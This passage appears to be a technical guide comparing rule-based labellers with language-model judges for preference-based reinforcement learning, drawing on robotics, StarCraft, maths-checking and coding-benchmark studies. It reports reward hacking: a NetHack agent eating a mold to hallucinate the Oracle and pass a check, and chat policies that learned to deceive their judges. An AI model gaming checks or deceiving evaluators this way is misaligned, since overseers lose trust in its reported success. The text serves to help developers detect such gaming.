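Tu and colleagues tested whether a judge could replace a scripted teacher on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. For each segment of ten time steps, a program printed the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read the coordinates for two segments and chose the better segment. They compared the judge with the scripted teacher, which used each task's built-in reward.

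When Tu and colleagues simply replaced the teacher with the judge on the button task, the judge's labels matched the teacher's only 58.2% of the time, and the arm performed poorly throughout training. They attribute this to what they call query ambiguity. Early in training, nearly every segment is a failure. In one pair, the arm drifts upwards in one segment and back and to the left in the other, and neither reaches the button. The teacher can still compare the two rewards, but it isn't obvious which segment a judge should prefer. If the errors were scattered, a close comparison would need about 37 times as many labels at 58.2% accuracy.

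Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, adds two fixes. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and discards the pair if the verdicts conflict. Tu and colleagues found that this worked better than recording a tie. It also prompts the model to write an imagined trajectory that reaches the goal better than the preferred segment, then adds a pair in which the imagined trajectory is labeled as preferred. The imagined movement doesn't have to be physically possible, because only the reward model learns from it.

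The first two columns of figures below come from training runs with and without the order check. The last column is a calculation. When a verdict flips with the order, exactly one of the two answers must match the teacher, so a single query on those pairs would be right half the time.

| Task | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, both orders | Pairs discarded | Predicted accuracy, one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
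| Button Press | 63.1% | 72.3% | 36.7% | 64.1% |
| Door Open | 60.1% | 65.2% | 37.9% | 59.4% |
| Door Unlock | 66.3% | 71.7% | 34.1% | 64.3% |
| Handle Pull | 61.1% | 67.7% | 37.4% | 61.1% |

The predictions are within about two points of the measured figures, so discarding the pairs on which the judge was guessing seems to explain nearly all of the improvement. The judge gave the same answer in both orders on the remaining pairs, but still disagreed with the teacher on 28% to 35% of them. More repetition is unlikely to fix these errors, because either the judge consistently misread the segments or the teacher's labels were questionable.

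Tu and colleagues trained agents on their labels for eight tasks, with a budget of 2,000 queries, 500,000 time steps and five runs per task. They report success rates comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of agents trained on the teacher's labels. On the button and drawer-opening tasks, their agents matched ones trained directly on the reward. On some other tasks, their agents learned more slowly than those trained on the teacher's labels.

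The judge's agents also learned from imagined trajectories and the teacher's agents did not, which weakens this result as evidence for the judge's labels. When Tu and colleagues removed the imagined trajectories and kept the judge's labels, success fell sharply. A closer comparison would give both groups the same extra pairs. The 70% figure is also specific to one small model. On the drawer-opening task, the larger GPT-4o labelled pairs more accurately, called more of them equal, and produced a better policy.

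### When the teacher is the biased party

An accuracy of 70% against a scripted teacher may understate how good the judge is. Tu and colleagues point out that the teacher picks a winner however small the difference in reward, while a sensible person or model might see no difference or prefer the other segment. If 40% of pairs were so close that the judge matched the teacher only half the time, 70% agreement overall would mean 83% agreement on the remaining pairs.

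The built-in reward can also be a poor guide to success. On the button task, the reward model trained on the judge's labels matched the built-in reward less closely than the one trained on the teacher's labels, yet the agent trained with it succeeded more often. Tu and colleagues suspect that the built-in reward is less effective than judging progress towards the goal, though they also mention the imagined trajectories as a possible cause.

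The maze experiment gives a clearer example of how this could happen. An agent moves a ball towards a target, and the built-in reward depends on the straight-line distance between the ball and the target. Walls make that distance misleading, because the ball may have to move away from the target to get around them.

| Maze | Agents using the teacher's labels | Agents using the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
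| Open | 58.7 ± 5.8 | 49.9 ± 4.3 |
| U-shaped | 45.0 ± 10.9 | 56.1 ± 8.5 |
| Medium | 6.7 ± 3.5 | 11.8 ± 3.3 |

Agents trained on the teacher's labels scored higher in the open maze, and those trained on the judge's labels scored higher in the other two, as one would expect if straight-line distance were the problem. However, the ranges are wide and the imagined trajectories again favoured the judge, so the results plausibly illustrate the problem but don't prove it.

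To investigate a low agreement rate, a developer can sort the disagreements by difference in reward. If most involve tiny differences, a larger margin for ties will remove them from both the test and the training data. If many involve large differences, someone should watch those segments before deciding which labeller to trust.

### Game recordings with two sets of labels

Stored recordings allow a cleaner comparison because the developer can train the same algorithm on two sets of labels. *O-MAPL* did this for all 19 of its StarCraft tasks, with one set from the rule based on each trajectory's source and the other from GPT-4o. The three simulated robot tasks had only rule-based labels, so they can't show which labeller is better.

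The paper publishes a win rate for each task. Averaged over the 19 tasks, they come to:

| Training method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate every preferred trajectory | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Fit a reward model, then train a policy on it | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| O-MAPL, which learns from the labels directly | 35.1% | 38.5% |

With O-MAPL, GPT-4o's labels produced the higher win rate on 18 of the 19 tasks. The exception was a game with 20 Zerg units against 23, where the rate fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. The other two methods in the table did better with GPT-4o's labels on every task.

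The published spreads are very wide. On the task with five Protoss units on each side, for example, O-MAPL won 54.3 ± 24.2% of games with rule-based labels and 61.5 ± 24.8% with GPT-4o's. No single task is convincing evidence, but a difference in the same direction on 18 of 19 tasks is unlikely to be chance. Given the imitation result, GPT-4o probably did choose better trajectories, because an agent that copies the preferred ones can improve only if they are better to copy.

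The main weakness of the comparison is that the rule used no information about what happened in a game, while GPT-4o was given details such as each unit's remaining health. A program could have used the same health readings to prefer the side with more surviving units. The experiment therefore supports choosing a judge that has this information over a rule that lacks it, but not choosing judges over rules in general. The choice of algorithm also mattered more than the choice of labeller. With the same rule-based labels, switching from the reward-model method to O-MAPL raised the average win rate by 10.7 points. Switching from rule-based to GPT-4o labels raised O-MAPL's average win rate by 3.4 points.

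A rule based on game data can still choose badly if it uses the wrong measure. Bui and colleagues argue that preferring the trajectory with the higher total reward can favour agents that attack constantly to collect reward while neglecting their health, position and teammates. Partly for this reason, they used GPT-4o for StarCraft. In their method, MisoDICE, GPT-4o labels 2,000 pairs from a mixed pool of expert and poor trajectories. O-MAPL then uses the labels to score trajectories, and the highest-scoring ones become the examples to imitate.

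The main results compare training methods rather than labellers, but they do indicate whether GPT-4o's labels were useful. Agents that imitated only the top-ranked trajectories earned an average return of 7.6 across 19 StarCraft tasks, compared with 6.9 for agents that imitated the whole pool. MisoDICE, which learned from both the top-ranked trajectories and the rest, earned 9.7. Its agents also tended to do best when the top group contained about 200 trajectories, which was the true number of expert trajectories. This suggests the labels contained useful information, but the training method again made more difference than the ranking alone. These results don't show whether a good rule would have ranked the trajectories better.

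### The same language model as judge and as attribute reader

Lyu and Rahmani compared the two approaches using the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Symbolic Preference Labeling, Llama fills in attributes and fixed rules turn them into a label. The researchers also prompted Llama to act as a judge and choose a verdict for each response itself, then converted its verdicts into preferences with the same ranking.

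Of the 465 pairs that the rules had labelled, the judge rated the two responses equally in 22. In the other 443, it agreed with the rules on 350 and preferred the opposite response on 93. Llama's direct verdict therefore contradicted the label derived from its answers to narrow questions in 21% of these 443 pairs.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train five copies of Google's Gemma-4-12B-it on each set of labels, with matched random seeds. On 1,319 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, models trained on the rules' labels refused 5.11 percentage points less often than models trained on the judge's labels (95% interval 4.69 to 5.53), or about 67 fewer refusals. The researchers found no detectable difference on 655 toxic requests.

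The rules reduced needless refusals without measurable harm elsewhere, which favours them at face value, but the pairs came from their own collection. The researchers kept only requests for which both labellers could produce a preference, then sampled the pairs so that certain combinations of verdicts were no more common than in the judge's collection. The comparison therefore excludes most cases that the rules can't handle, such as the curious question about dangerous chemical reactions. A developer using the judge in practice would have it label those cases too.

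The makeup of the set may explain some of the difference in refusals. In about 81% of the 465 pairs, the rules preferred an answer to a refusal. If that share also holds for the 443 pairs, a judge that reversed 21% of labels at random would prefer an answer in only 68% of them, and a model trained on its labels would probably refuse more. Either random errors or a consistent preference for caution could therefore produce the higher refusal rate. Human labels for the 93 disputed pairs would help to separate these explanations and show how often the judge was right.

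The judge also had less context. Its prompt listed the sensitive topics and described each rule in a sentence, but omitted the attribute definitions that Llama had when it filled in the attributes. Adding these definitions to the judge's prompt might remove some of the disagreements with almost no extra effort.

The refusal rates come from a program that searches the first 400 characters of each reply for typical refusal wording. A reply that doesn't match the patterns may still be useless, and one that answers a toxic request may contain nothing harmful. The interval of 4.69 to 5.53 covers variation between training runs, but not errors in the detector or the choice of pairs. The lack of a detectable difference on toxic requests doesn't show that the two sets of models are equally safe, because the researchers had not set a threshold for a negligible difference.

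### Answer checkers that reject correct answers

Rules do worse when a correct result can take many forms. If the reference answer to a mathematics problem is the interval (2, ∞), then "x > 2" is also correct, but a checker needs a rule that treats the two as equivalent. The problem is worse for matrices, sets and piecewise functions.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), part of a project called Principia, compared how math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged whether answers of this kind were equivalent to the reference. People reviewed 168 cases in which the two disagreed and found that o3 was right in 158 (94.05%) and math-verify in 10.

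The sample leaves out every answer on which o3 and math-verify agreed, including any that both judged wrongly, so o3's 94% and math-verify's 6% are not their overall accuracy rates. The figures are strong evidence that o3 was the better choice for complicated expressions, but disagreements over simple numerical answers might be rare enough that the choice of checker hardly matters.

The choice of checker also affected training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained language models on 248,000 problems that require complex mathematical answers. They report the best results when a strong language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers and the training data excluded multiple-choice questions. Three models trained this way improved by 10 to 18 points on the project's benchmark. Because o3 graded that benchmark, some of the gain could come from wrong answers that both o3 and GPT-OSS-120B accept. However,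 training on the collection also raised scores by 7.5 to 17.5 points on the 2024 AIME competition, whose numerical answers are easy to check. This suggests the models became better at mathematics, not just at satisfying a lenient grader.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained policies with rewards from a language model that compared several answers. These policies outperformed policies trained with a rule-based checker, even on problems with easily checked answers. But the researchers had first trained the judge on problems with verifiable answers, so it was closer to a judge trained by rules than to a merely prompted model. It also outperformed prompted judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

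Language models can also make false rejections, as hand-written rules do. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared general models prompted as judges with models that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The test has 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer and a response that experts marked as correct or incorrect. About 45% of the responses were correct.

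| Checker | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, fine-tuned for checking | 91.0% | 84.8% | about 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model | 83.5% | 93.7% | about 25% |

The fine-tuned checker was too strict and the general judge was too lenient. In mathematics, xVerify-9B-C accepted only 54.1% of correct answers, compared with 92.0% for the Qwen judge. In these settings the judges could output only eight tokens, so they could not reason before answering and would probably have done better with a higher limit.

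The difference between the last two columns is how much more reward a correct answer earns than a wrong one, on average, in training. It is about 0.81 for xVerify and 0.69 for the Qwen judge. By this measure xVerify, the stricter checker, gives the clearer signal, provided its false rejections are scattered across different forms of answer. If it rejects every correct matrix, the policy earns nothing for solving matrix problems and may drift towards whatever wrong answers the checker accepts. Developers should therefore measure false rejections separately for each form of answer.

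### The same problem in web tasks

Web agents have the same problem, because there are often several ways to complete a task on a website. In *AgentRewardBench*, only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful passed the rule-based checks. The effect on preference labels depends on how the developer pairs the runs.

Suppose the checks never approve a failed run. When they compare a successful run with a failed one, they give the correct label 55.9% of the time and a tie otherwise. The signal is weaker, but the labels are never reversed. When they compare two successful runs, they approve exactly one in 2 × 0.559 × 0.441, or 49%, of pairs, assuming they approve each run independently. They then prefer the approved run even though both succeeded. If the checks approve a purchase made through the main menu but miss one made through the search box, the agent learns to avoid the search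 box. This habit might be harmless on one website but handicap the agent on another with a poor menu.

A judge that compares the final page with the user's request can accept both routes, but it may also accept a run that filled in the form and never submitted it. The developer can reduce both problems by checking for a result that all successful routes share, such as a new order in the shop's database. If no such record exists, a judge may be the better choice.

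### Which errors each labeller tends to make

The comparisons suggest different patterns of error for different labellers:

| Labeller | Scattered errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Verdicts that vary between runs or flip when the order is random | Misread rules, missing state, a weakness for persuasive wording |
| Scripted teacher | Near-ties that it settles by tiny differences in reward | A reward that measures the wrong thing, such as distance through a wall |
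| Rule based on the data's source | Expert games that went badly and poor games that went well | Habits of the expert that have nothing to do with skill |
| Rule-based answer checker | Few, because the same answer gets the same verdict | Correct answers in an unfamiliar form |
| Rules applied to a model's attributes | Isolated misreadings of a request | An attribute that the model assigns too often |

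A program that always labels a given game the same way can still make errors that average out. If an expert team loses because of bad luck, a rule based on the team's grade will mislabel that game every time, but the error isn't tied to any particular tactic. Over many games, the reward model can learn that the expert team's usual tactics are better.

A judge whose labels vary randomly can also make consistent errors. Tu and colleagues removed most of the random labels by checking both orders, and about three in ten of the remaining labels still disagreed with the teacher. In general, more labels and noise-tolerant training help with random variation. A judge that consistently misapplies the rules needs better context, and a hand-written rule that measures the wrong fact needs rewriting.

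### Running a comparison

A developer can avoid most of the weaknesses in these studies with a fairly small experiment. The developer would choose the pairs without using either labeller, so that the test doesn't leave out cases that one of them handles badly, and would give both labellers the same facts. They would then train a separate agent on each set of labels, with the same algorithm and the same extra data, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Finally, they would score the agents on an outcome that neither labeller used, such as games won or parcels that customers received.

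The developer can find out which labeller is more accurate by having people label only the pairs on which the two disagree. Pairs on which they agree add equally to both accuracies, and when they pick different winners, exactly one is right unless the pair is really a tie. If people sided with the rules on 60 of Lyu and Rahmani's 93 disputed pairs and with the judge on 33, the rules would be more accurate by (60 − 33)/443, or 6.1 percentage points. Sorting those 93 pairs by topic would also show whether the errors clustered. A smaller sample of the pairs on which the labellers agreed is still worth checking, because both labellers can make the same mistake.

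## Checking whether the labels reward the wrong thing

A rule can run exactly as written and still train the wrong behaviour. Training raises the proxy objective, the quantity the labels reward, and this may match the real aim only for the kinds of behaviour the rule's writers had in mind. The warehouse rule that puts collisions first ranks a parked robot above one that makes three deliveries and has one collision. Even if the sensors, code and labels are all correct, a robot trained this way may never deliver a parcel.

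The link between the proxy and the aim is weakest in situations that nobody considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on a program that identifies the terrain. The designer never thought of lava, so when the robot meets some, the program returns a meaningless answer, the reward takes an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive in. The warehouse has a similar gap because its impact sensors are only on the shelves. They measure collisions well as long as robots work alone, but if staff start to use the aisles, the sensors will record no collision when a robot swerves into a person to avoid a shelf.

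DeepMind (2020) calls exploiting such loopholes "specification gaming" and attributes it to the description of the task, not the learning algorithm. If that is right, a better algorithm won't fix the problem and may find the loophole sooner.

### Why an accuracy test can miss the problem

Suppose the warehouse robot has 1,000 possible behaviours, and the rule ranks 999 of them in the same order as people would. In the remaining one, the robot carries the same parcel past the scanner again and again. The rule ranks this behaviour first and people rank it last. A random pair of behaviours has a 2 in 1,000 chance of including it, so the rule agrees with people on 99.8% of pairs. But a policy that searches for the highest-scoring behaviour will still end up with this one.

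A test on 500 random pairs would miss this behaviour 37% of the time, since 0.998⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Otherwise it would usually turn up one or two disagreements, which are easy to dismiss as slips. Many real policies would never find the behaviour, because they don't search every possibility. In those cases the rule works only because the policy explores badly, and it may stop working when someone improves the policy.

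Training can also go wrong when the rule is correct. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Pong with labels from a scripted teacher that followed the game's reward. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early labels didn't cover the policy's later behaviour, and the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. Labelling new behaviour throughout training helps with this problem, but it doesn't correct a faulty rule, because the new labels have the same fault.

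### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

*Motif* provides the clearest example of an agent passing the check but failing the task. It trained NetHack agents with a reward learned from Llama 2's preferences between game messages. In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character more than five levels down in the dungeon. The agent received the learned reward, plus 50 points from the environment for finding her.

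No method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the two rewards combined, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. Klissarov and colleagues then looked at how it was doing this and found that it almost never went past the first level. Instead, it had learned the following routine:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, turns up.
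2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks.
4. Stay alive until the monster, which keeps changing its appearance during the hallucination, looks like the Oracle.

The environment's program checked whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it declared the task complete.

Agents trained only on the environment's reward did not find this trick. Llama 2's preferences were mostly sensible, and training on them gave the agent the skills that the trick requires. The environment's check then rewarded the agent for misusing those skills. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards produce bad behaviour together although each leads to acceptable behaviour alone. That description seems to slightly understate the flaw in the check, which had the same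 loophole all along. Agents trained on it alone were not skilled enough to exploit it.

The agents whose judge had a reworded prompt did go down the dungeon to look for the Oracle, but the check was the same, so the loophole could still be exploited. A team that had tried only the reworded prompt would have concluded that its check was sound. The researchers also tried a corrected task that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though it succeeded less often than before. A more general fix would be to have the program read the character's true identity from the game's internal state, which the hallucination does not alter.

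A developer who combines a judge with a rule should test them together, because testing Llama 2's labels and the environment's check separately would probably have revealed nothing alarming.

### What people reward that a script does not

Comparing human labels with labels from a scripted teacher is another way to look for a faulty proxy. Christiano and colleagues did this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with 700 human labels per robot task and 5,500 per game:

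| Task | Human labels compared with scripted ones | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most robot tasks | Slightly less effective | Not given |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Much more effective | People favoured clips in which the robot stood upright |
| Most Atari games | Similar or slightly worse, often like having 40% fewer labels | Mistakes, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling |
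| Qbert | Worse, and the agent never beat the first level | Short clips of this game are confusing |
| Enduro | More effective | People gave credit for any progress towards passing a car |

Ant's built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than people's preference for the same thing. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. People could see that the agent was getting closer to passing one, and agents trained on their labels did better than agents trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm.

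These results are less precise than they look, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results are averages of three or five. The measure also favours the scripted teacher, because Christiano and colleagues scored every agent on the task's built-in reward, which the teacher's labels follow. If people preferred some behaviour that the reward leaves out, agents trained on their labels would score lower for it. The wins for human labels on Ant and Enduro are therefore more informative than their narrow losses elsewhere.

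People can also label goals that nobody has a formula for. The researchers used 900 labels, collected in less than an hour, to teach the one-legged Hopper robot to do repeated backflips.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* suggests that the two kinds of label also differ because people may attend to one part of a segment and ignore the rest, whereas a scripted teacher adds up the reward from every step. Only one of the three training methods it tested did much worse with scripted labels. That method works reasonably well with labels from people, but a developer who relied on scripted labels alone might have rejected it.

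Human labels can also reward the wrong thing. In the same experiments, one method trained on 200 human labels for Hopper learned to stand still, although the task was to move forward. The labelling instructions asked people to favour behaviour such as keeping balance and not falling over, and a robot that stands still does both. That may explain the failure, but the method didn't fail this way with other numbers of labels, so the cause may be the particular sample. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) also reports that agents exploited reward models learned from people.

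### Experts who write down the wrong goal

The warehouse rule might look like a beginner's mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people with training in reinforcement learning write rewards. They gave 30 participants, mostly PhD students, an hour each to train an agent in a very simple world.

The world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

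Even so, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that did not encode the task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 0.5 |
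| Neither | 1.0 |

An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step without ever eating, even though the order looks sensible. Trips to the food can earn more or less than that, depending on the distance. The agent has a 73% chance (0.9³) of reaching food 3 steps away before it becomes thirsty, and a 39% chance (0.9⁹) if the food is 9 steps away. If it turns back whenever it gets thirsty, it earns roughly 0.6 per step by making trips at the shorter distance and 0.4 at the longer one. The best policy under this reward is therefore to eat when the food is near and stay hungry when it is far away. The same participant had warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water.

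Booth and colleagues trace most of these failures to participants ranking the four states by how good they seemed and turning the ranking into numbers, which happened in 83% of the sessions. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time, so a mediocre state it can stay in may be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach.

Preference labels can also make this mistake. A scripted teacher that used the participant's four numbers would prefer a short clip of the agent drinking to one in which it sets out for the food and becomes thirsty on the way. A teacher that counted only the steps on which the agent isn't hungry would rate the two clips equally, because neither includes a meal. The clips have to be long enough to include the result that makes the effort worthwhile.

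Trial and error also led many participants to discard good reward functions. They tried four each on average. Among the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected one that performed far better with at least one standard algorithm. One rejected reward scored 138,092 over the course of training with the DDQN algorithm, while the reward the participant chose scored 1,031.

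Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions with the same learning algorithm at two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8. The discount factor controls how much the agent values later rewards. When they ranked the functions by performance at each setting, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A single successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is good, because the reward may suit only that algorithm and those settings.

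The sessions were short and used one artificial world, and some participants qualified as experts by having passed a course. Professionals with a week to work would probably do better, but their tasks would also be much harder than choosing four numbers, and they would rarely have a perfect measure of success to check against. Nobody in the study trained on preference labels. Converting rewards to comparisons discards their scale, which might reduce the sensitivity to settings but would not correct a wrong ranking.

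### Tests that reject correct code

Software tests are among the most carefully written rules in use, but recent audits show that many of them measure the wrong thing. The audits examined benchmark tests, which evaluate finished models rather than provide preference labels. The same faults would matter in training, though, because developers also use similar tests to produce rewards and preference pairs.

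SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model sees the bug report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model can't see. Three software engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems (about 82), so at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

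In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three faults.

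These tests reward memory as well as skill, so a model that had learned the answers could outscore a better programmer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

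OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated agents supervised by researchers identified 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken. Engineers working in groups of five reviewed the same suspicious tasks and put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

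An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The engineers' figure also includes tasks with lenient tests, which are broken but easy to pass. Without those tasks, it falls to about 25%, close to the audit's estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

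If a developer used such tests to label pairs of fixes, those that were only too strict would produce ties and arbitrary preferences. A test that is both too strict and too lenient is worse, because it can reverse the label by passing an incomplete fix that uses the expected name and failing a complete one that doesn't. Such tests may not be rare, since the engineers often found more than one fault in the same task.

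A solution copied from a project's history can pass even a perfect test. A developer who writes a labelling rule should therefore decide in advance how to label a run that reaches the right result by forbidden means.

### Judges under training pressure

Training against a judge also creates a proxy objective, which is whatever the judge scores highly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied the effects of training policies against judges for a long time. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the reference judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others scored directly. They then trained small chat models to get high scores from each of these judges and had the reference judge score the results.

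| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Trained policy, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, direct | 0.878 | Exploited the training judge |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 0.897 | Exploited the training judge |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 0.860 | Exploited the training judge |
| 4 billion, reasoning, first trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Very good |
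| 8 billion, reasoning, first trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Very good |

Agreement, measured here by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, barely predicted the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced a policy that exploited it, while one of the two with the lowest produced a policy that the reference judge rated highly. Policies took longer to learn to exploit larger direct judges, but by the end they had exploited all of them. Exploitation also occurred when the judges compared pairs, and it was severe even with a direct judge that agreed with the reference on 90% of pairs.

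When the researchers read the answers from a highly rated policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge instead of doing what users asked. The answers also deceived a different model, GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark, and the policy outscored several much stronger models on the benchmark's creative-writing questions. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target the deception, but the judge still missed it.

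The study used small policies and judges from 2025, so it doesn't show how well today's strongest judges would perform. It shows that a test on existing answers can't establish whether the labels reward the wrong thing, because training produces answers that were not in the test. It also casts doubt on the common practice of checking one judge with another. The same tricks may work on both language models, so the second judge's approval is not independent evidence that the first was right.

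### Are rules safer because people can read them?

Rules are easier to repair than a judge once someone notices a fault, because people can inspect rules, whereas a judge's criteria are spread across billions of parameters. If someone notices an agent hallucinating the Oracle, they can easily find the faulty condition and correct it with a few lines of code. An engineer who wonders why a good fix failed can find `get_annotation` in the test. By contrast, Liu and colleagues knew exactly how their policy was deceiving the judge and still couldn't write instructions that stopped it.

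Reading a rule is much less reliable for finding faults before training, because readers see the conditions it contains, while the trouble comes from behaviour they haven't imagined. More than half of the participants in the grid-world study submitted reward functions that failed, even though each was only four numbers in a table, about as easy to read as a reward function gets. The SWE-bench tests had passed a review by three engineers per problem. A reader would have had to think of a yellow mold to spot the fault in the Oracle check.

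A reward model trained on a rule's labels can't be read the way the rule can. The Pong agents' scripted teacher was clear and correct, but the reward model still learned only part of what it taught. A readable rule should be easier to fix than a judge, but that doesn't justify testing it less.

### A checking procedure

These checks apply to judges and rules alike:

1. Have people compare pairs that nobody used to design the rule or the judge's prompt.
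2. Label deliberately odd trajectories.
3. Train on the labels briefly and watch what the policy does.
4. During full training, compare the proxy with an independent measure.

People should compare some held-out pairs chosen at random, to estimate the labeller's overall accuracy, and others drawn from the trajectories it ranks highest. In the example with 1,000 behaviours, 500 random pairs could easily miss the robot that carries one parcel in circles, but anyone who watched the top-ranked trajectory would see it immediately. People should also compare new pairs from the policy as it changes, because the original pairs soon stop representing its behaviour.

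**Odd trajectories.** The developer should ask colleagues to invent behaviour that scores well and achieves nothing, preferably colleagues who didn't write the rule. For the warehouse, with the two segments from before (A has three deliveries and a collision, B has two deliveries and none), they might suggest these:

| Invented behaviour | Strict priority | Weighted sum | What people would want |
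|---|---|---|---|
| Carries one parcel past the scanner five times and uses 60 units | Beats both | Beats both, with 44 points | Lose to both |
| Makes three deliveries, knocks over a worker and uses 40 units | Beats both | Beats both, with 26 points | Lose to both |

Changing the weights would not fix either result, because the rule lacks the necessary facts. It should count each parcel's identification number only once and use a sensor that detects contact with people. For a judge, the equivalent cases are answers that contain self-praise, claim success when the log shows failure, or give a confident excuse for doing nothing.

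Training a small policy for a few hours may expose a loophole in the labels that nobody thought of. It is worth repeating the run with several random seeds, at least two algorithms and more than one layout, because a labeller that works in one setting may fail in another. Someone should watch recordings from every run, including the successful ones. Watching the Oracle agent play showed the researchers that its 30% success rate was not the breakthrough it had seemed.

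A short run that goes well doesn't prove that a longer one will. In the study of judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps, then shot up as the policies apparently discovered what earned high scores. A 300-step run would have shown no problem. A sudden jump in score is therefore a reason to stop and read or watch the results before trusting the score.

**The gap between the proxy and an independent measure.** The measure should come from a source that the labeller doesn't use and the policy can't influence. For the warehouse, it could be the number of parcels that customers confirm receiving. These invented figures show what to look for:

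| Checkpoint | Rule's average score | Parcels received per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | 24 | 17 |
| 4 | 41 | 11 |

The score and the deliveries rise together until checkpoint 3. Then the score jumps by 17 points while deliveries fall by 6 an hour. The developer should go back to checkpoint 3, watch what the robot does at checkpoint 4, and either rewrite the rule or correct it with some human preferences before training again. In the Oracle task, the depth the agent reached would have provided the same check on the score, because an agent on the first level can't have met a character who lives below the fifth.

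Chat answers may have no such record, in which case people will have to read a sample at each checkpoint. The developer should also keep the independent measure out of training. If training rewards the robot for confirmed parcels, it may learn to deliver only to customers who always confirm, and the team will need another measure to detect this.

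## Counting the cost

A rule takes a lot of work to write and costs almost nothing to run. A judge is quicker to set up, but the team pays for every label. The cheaper option depends mainly on how many labels a project needs and how often its environment changes.

### Fixed costs and costs per label

| | Rule-based oracle | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first label | Engineering, expert time to settle the criteria, validation | Prompt design, collecting context, validation |
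| For each label | A moment of computing | Tokens, including retries and repeated queries |
| Upkeep | Rewriting and retesting when the environment or goal changes | Editing the prompt, buying new labels, retesting after a change of model |

If F is the fixed cost and v the cost per label, then n labels cost F + vn. The two labellers cost the same at

$$n^* = \frac{F_{\text{rule}} - F_{\text{judge}}}{v_{\text{judge}} - v_{\text{rule}}}$$

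The judge is cheaper below n\*, and the rule is cheaper above it.

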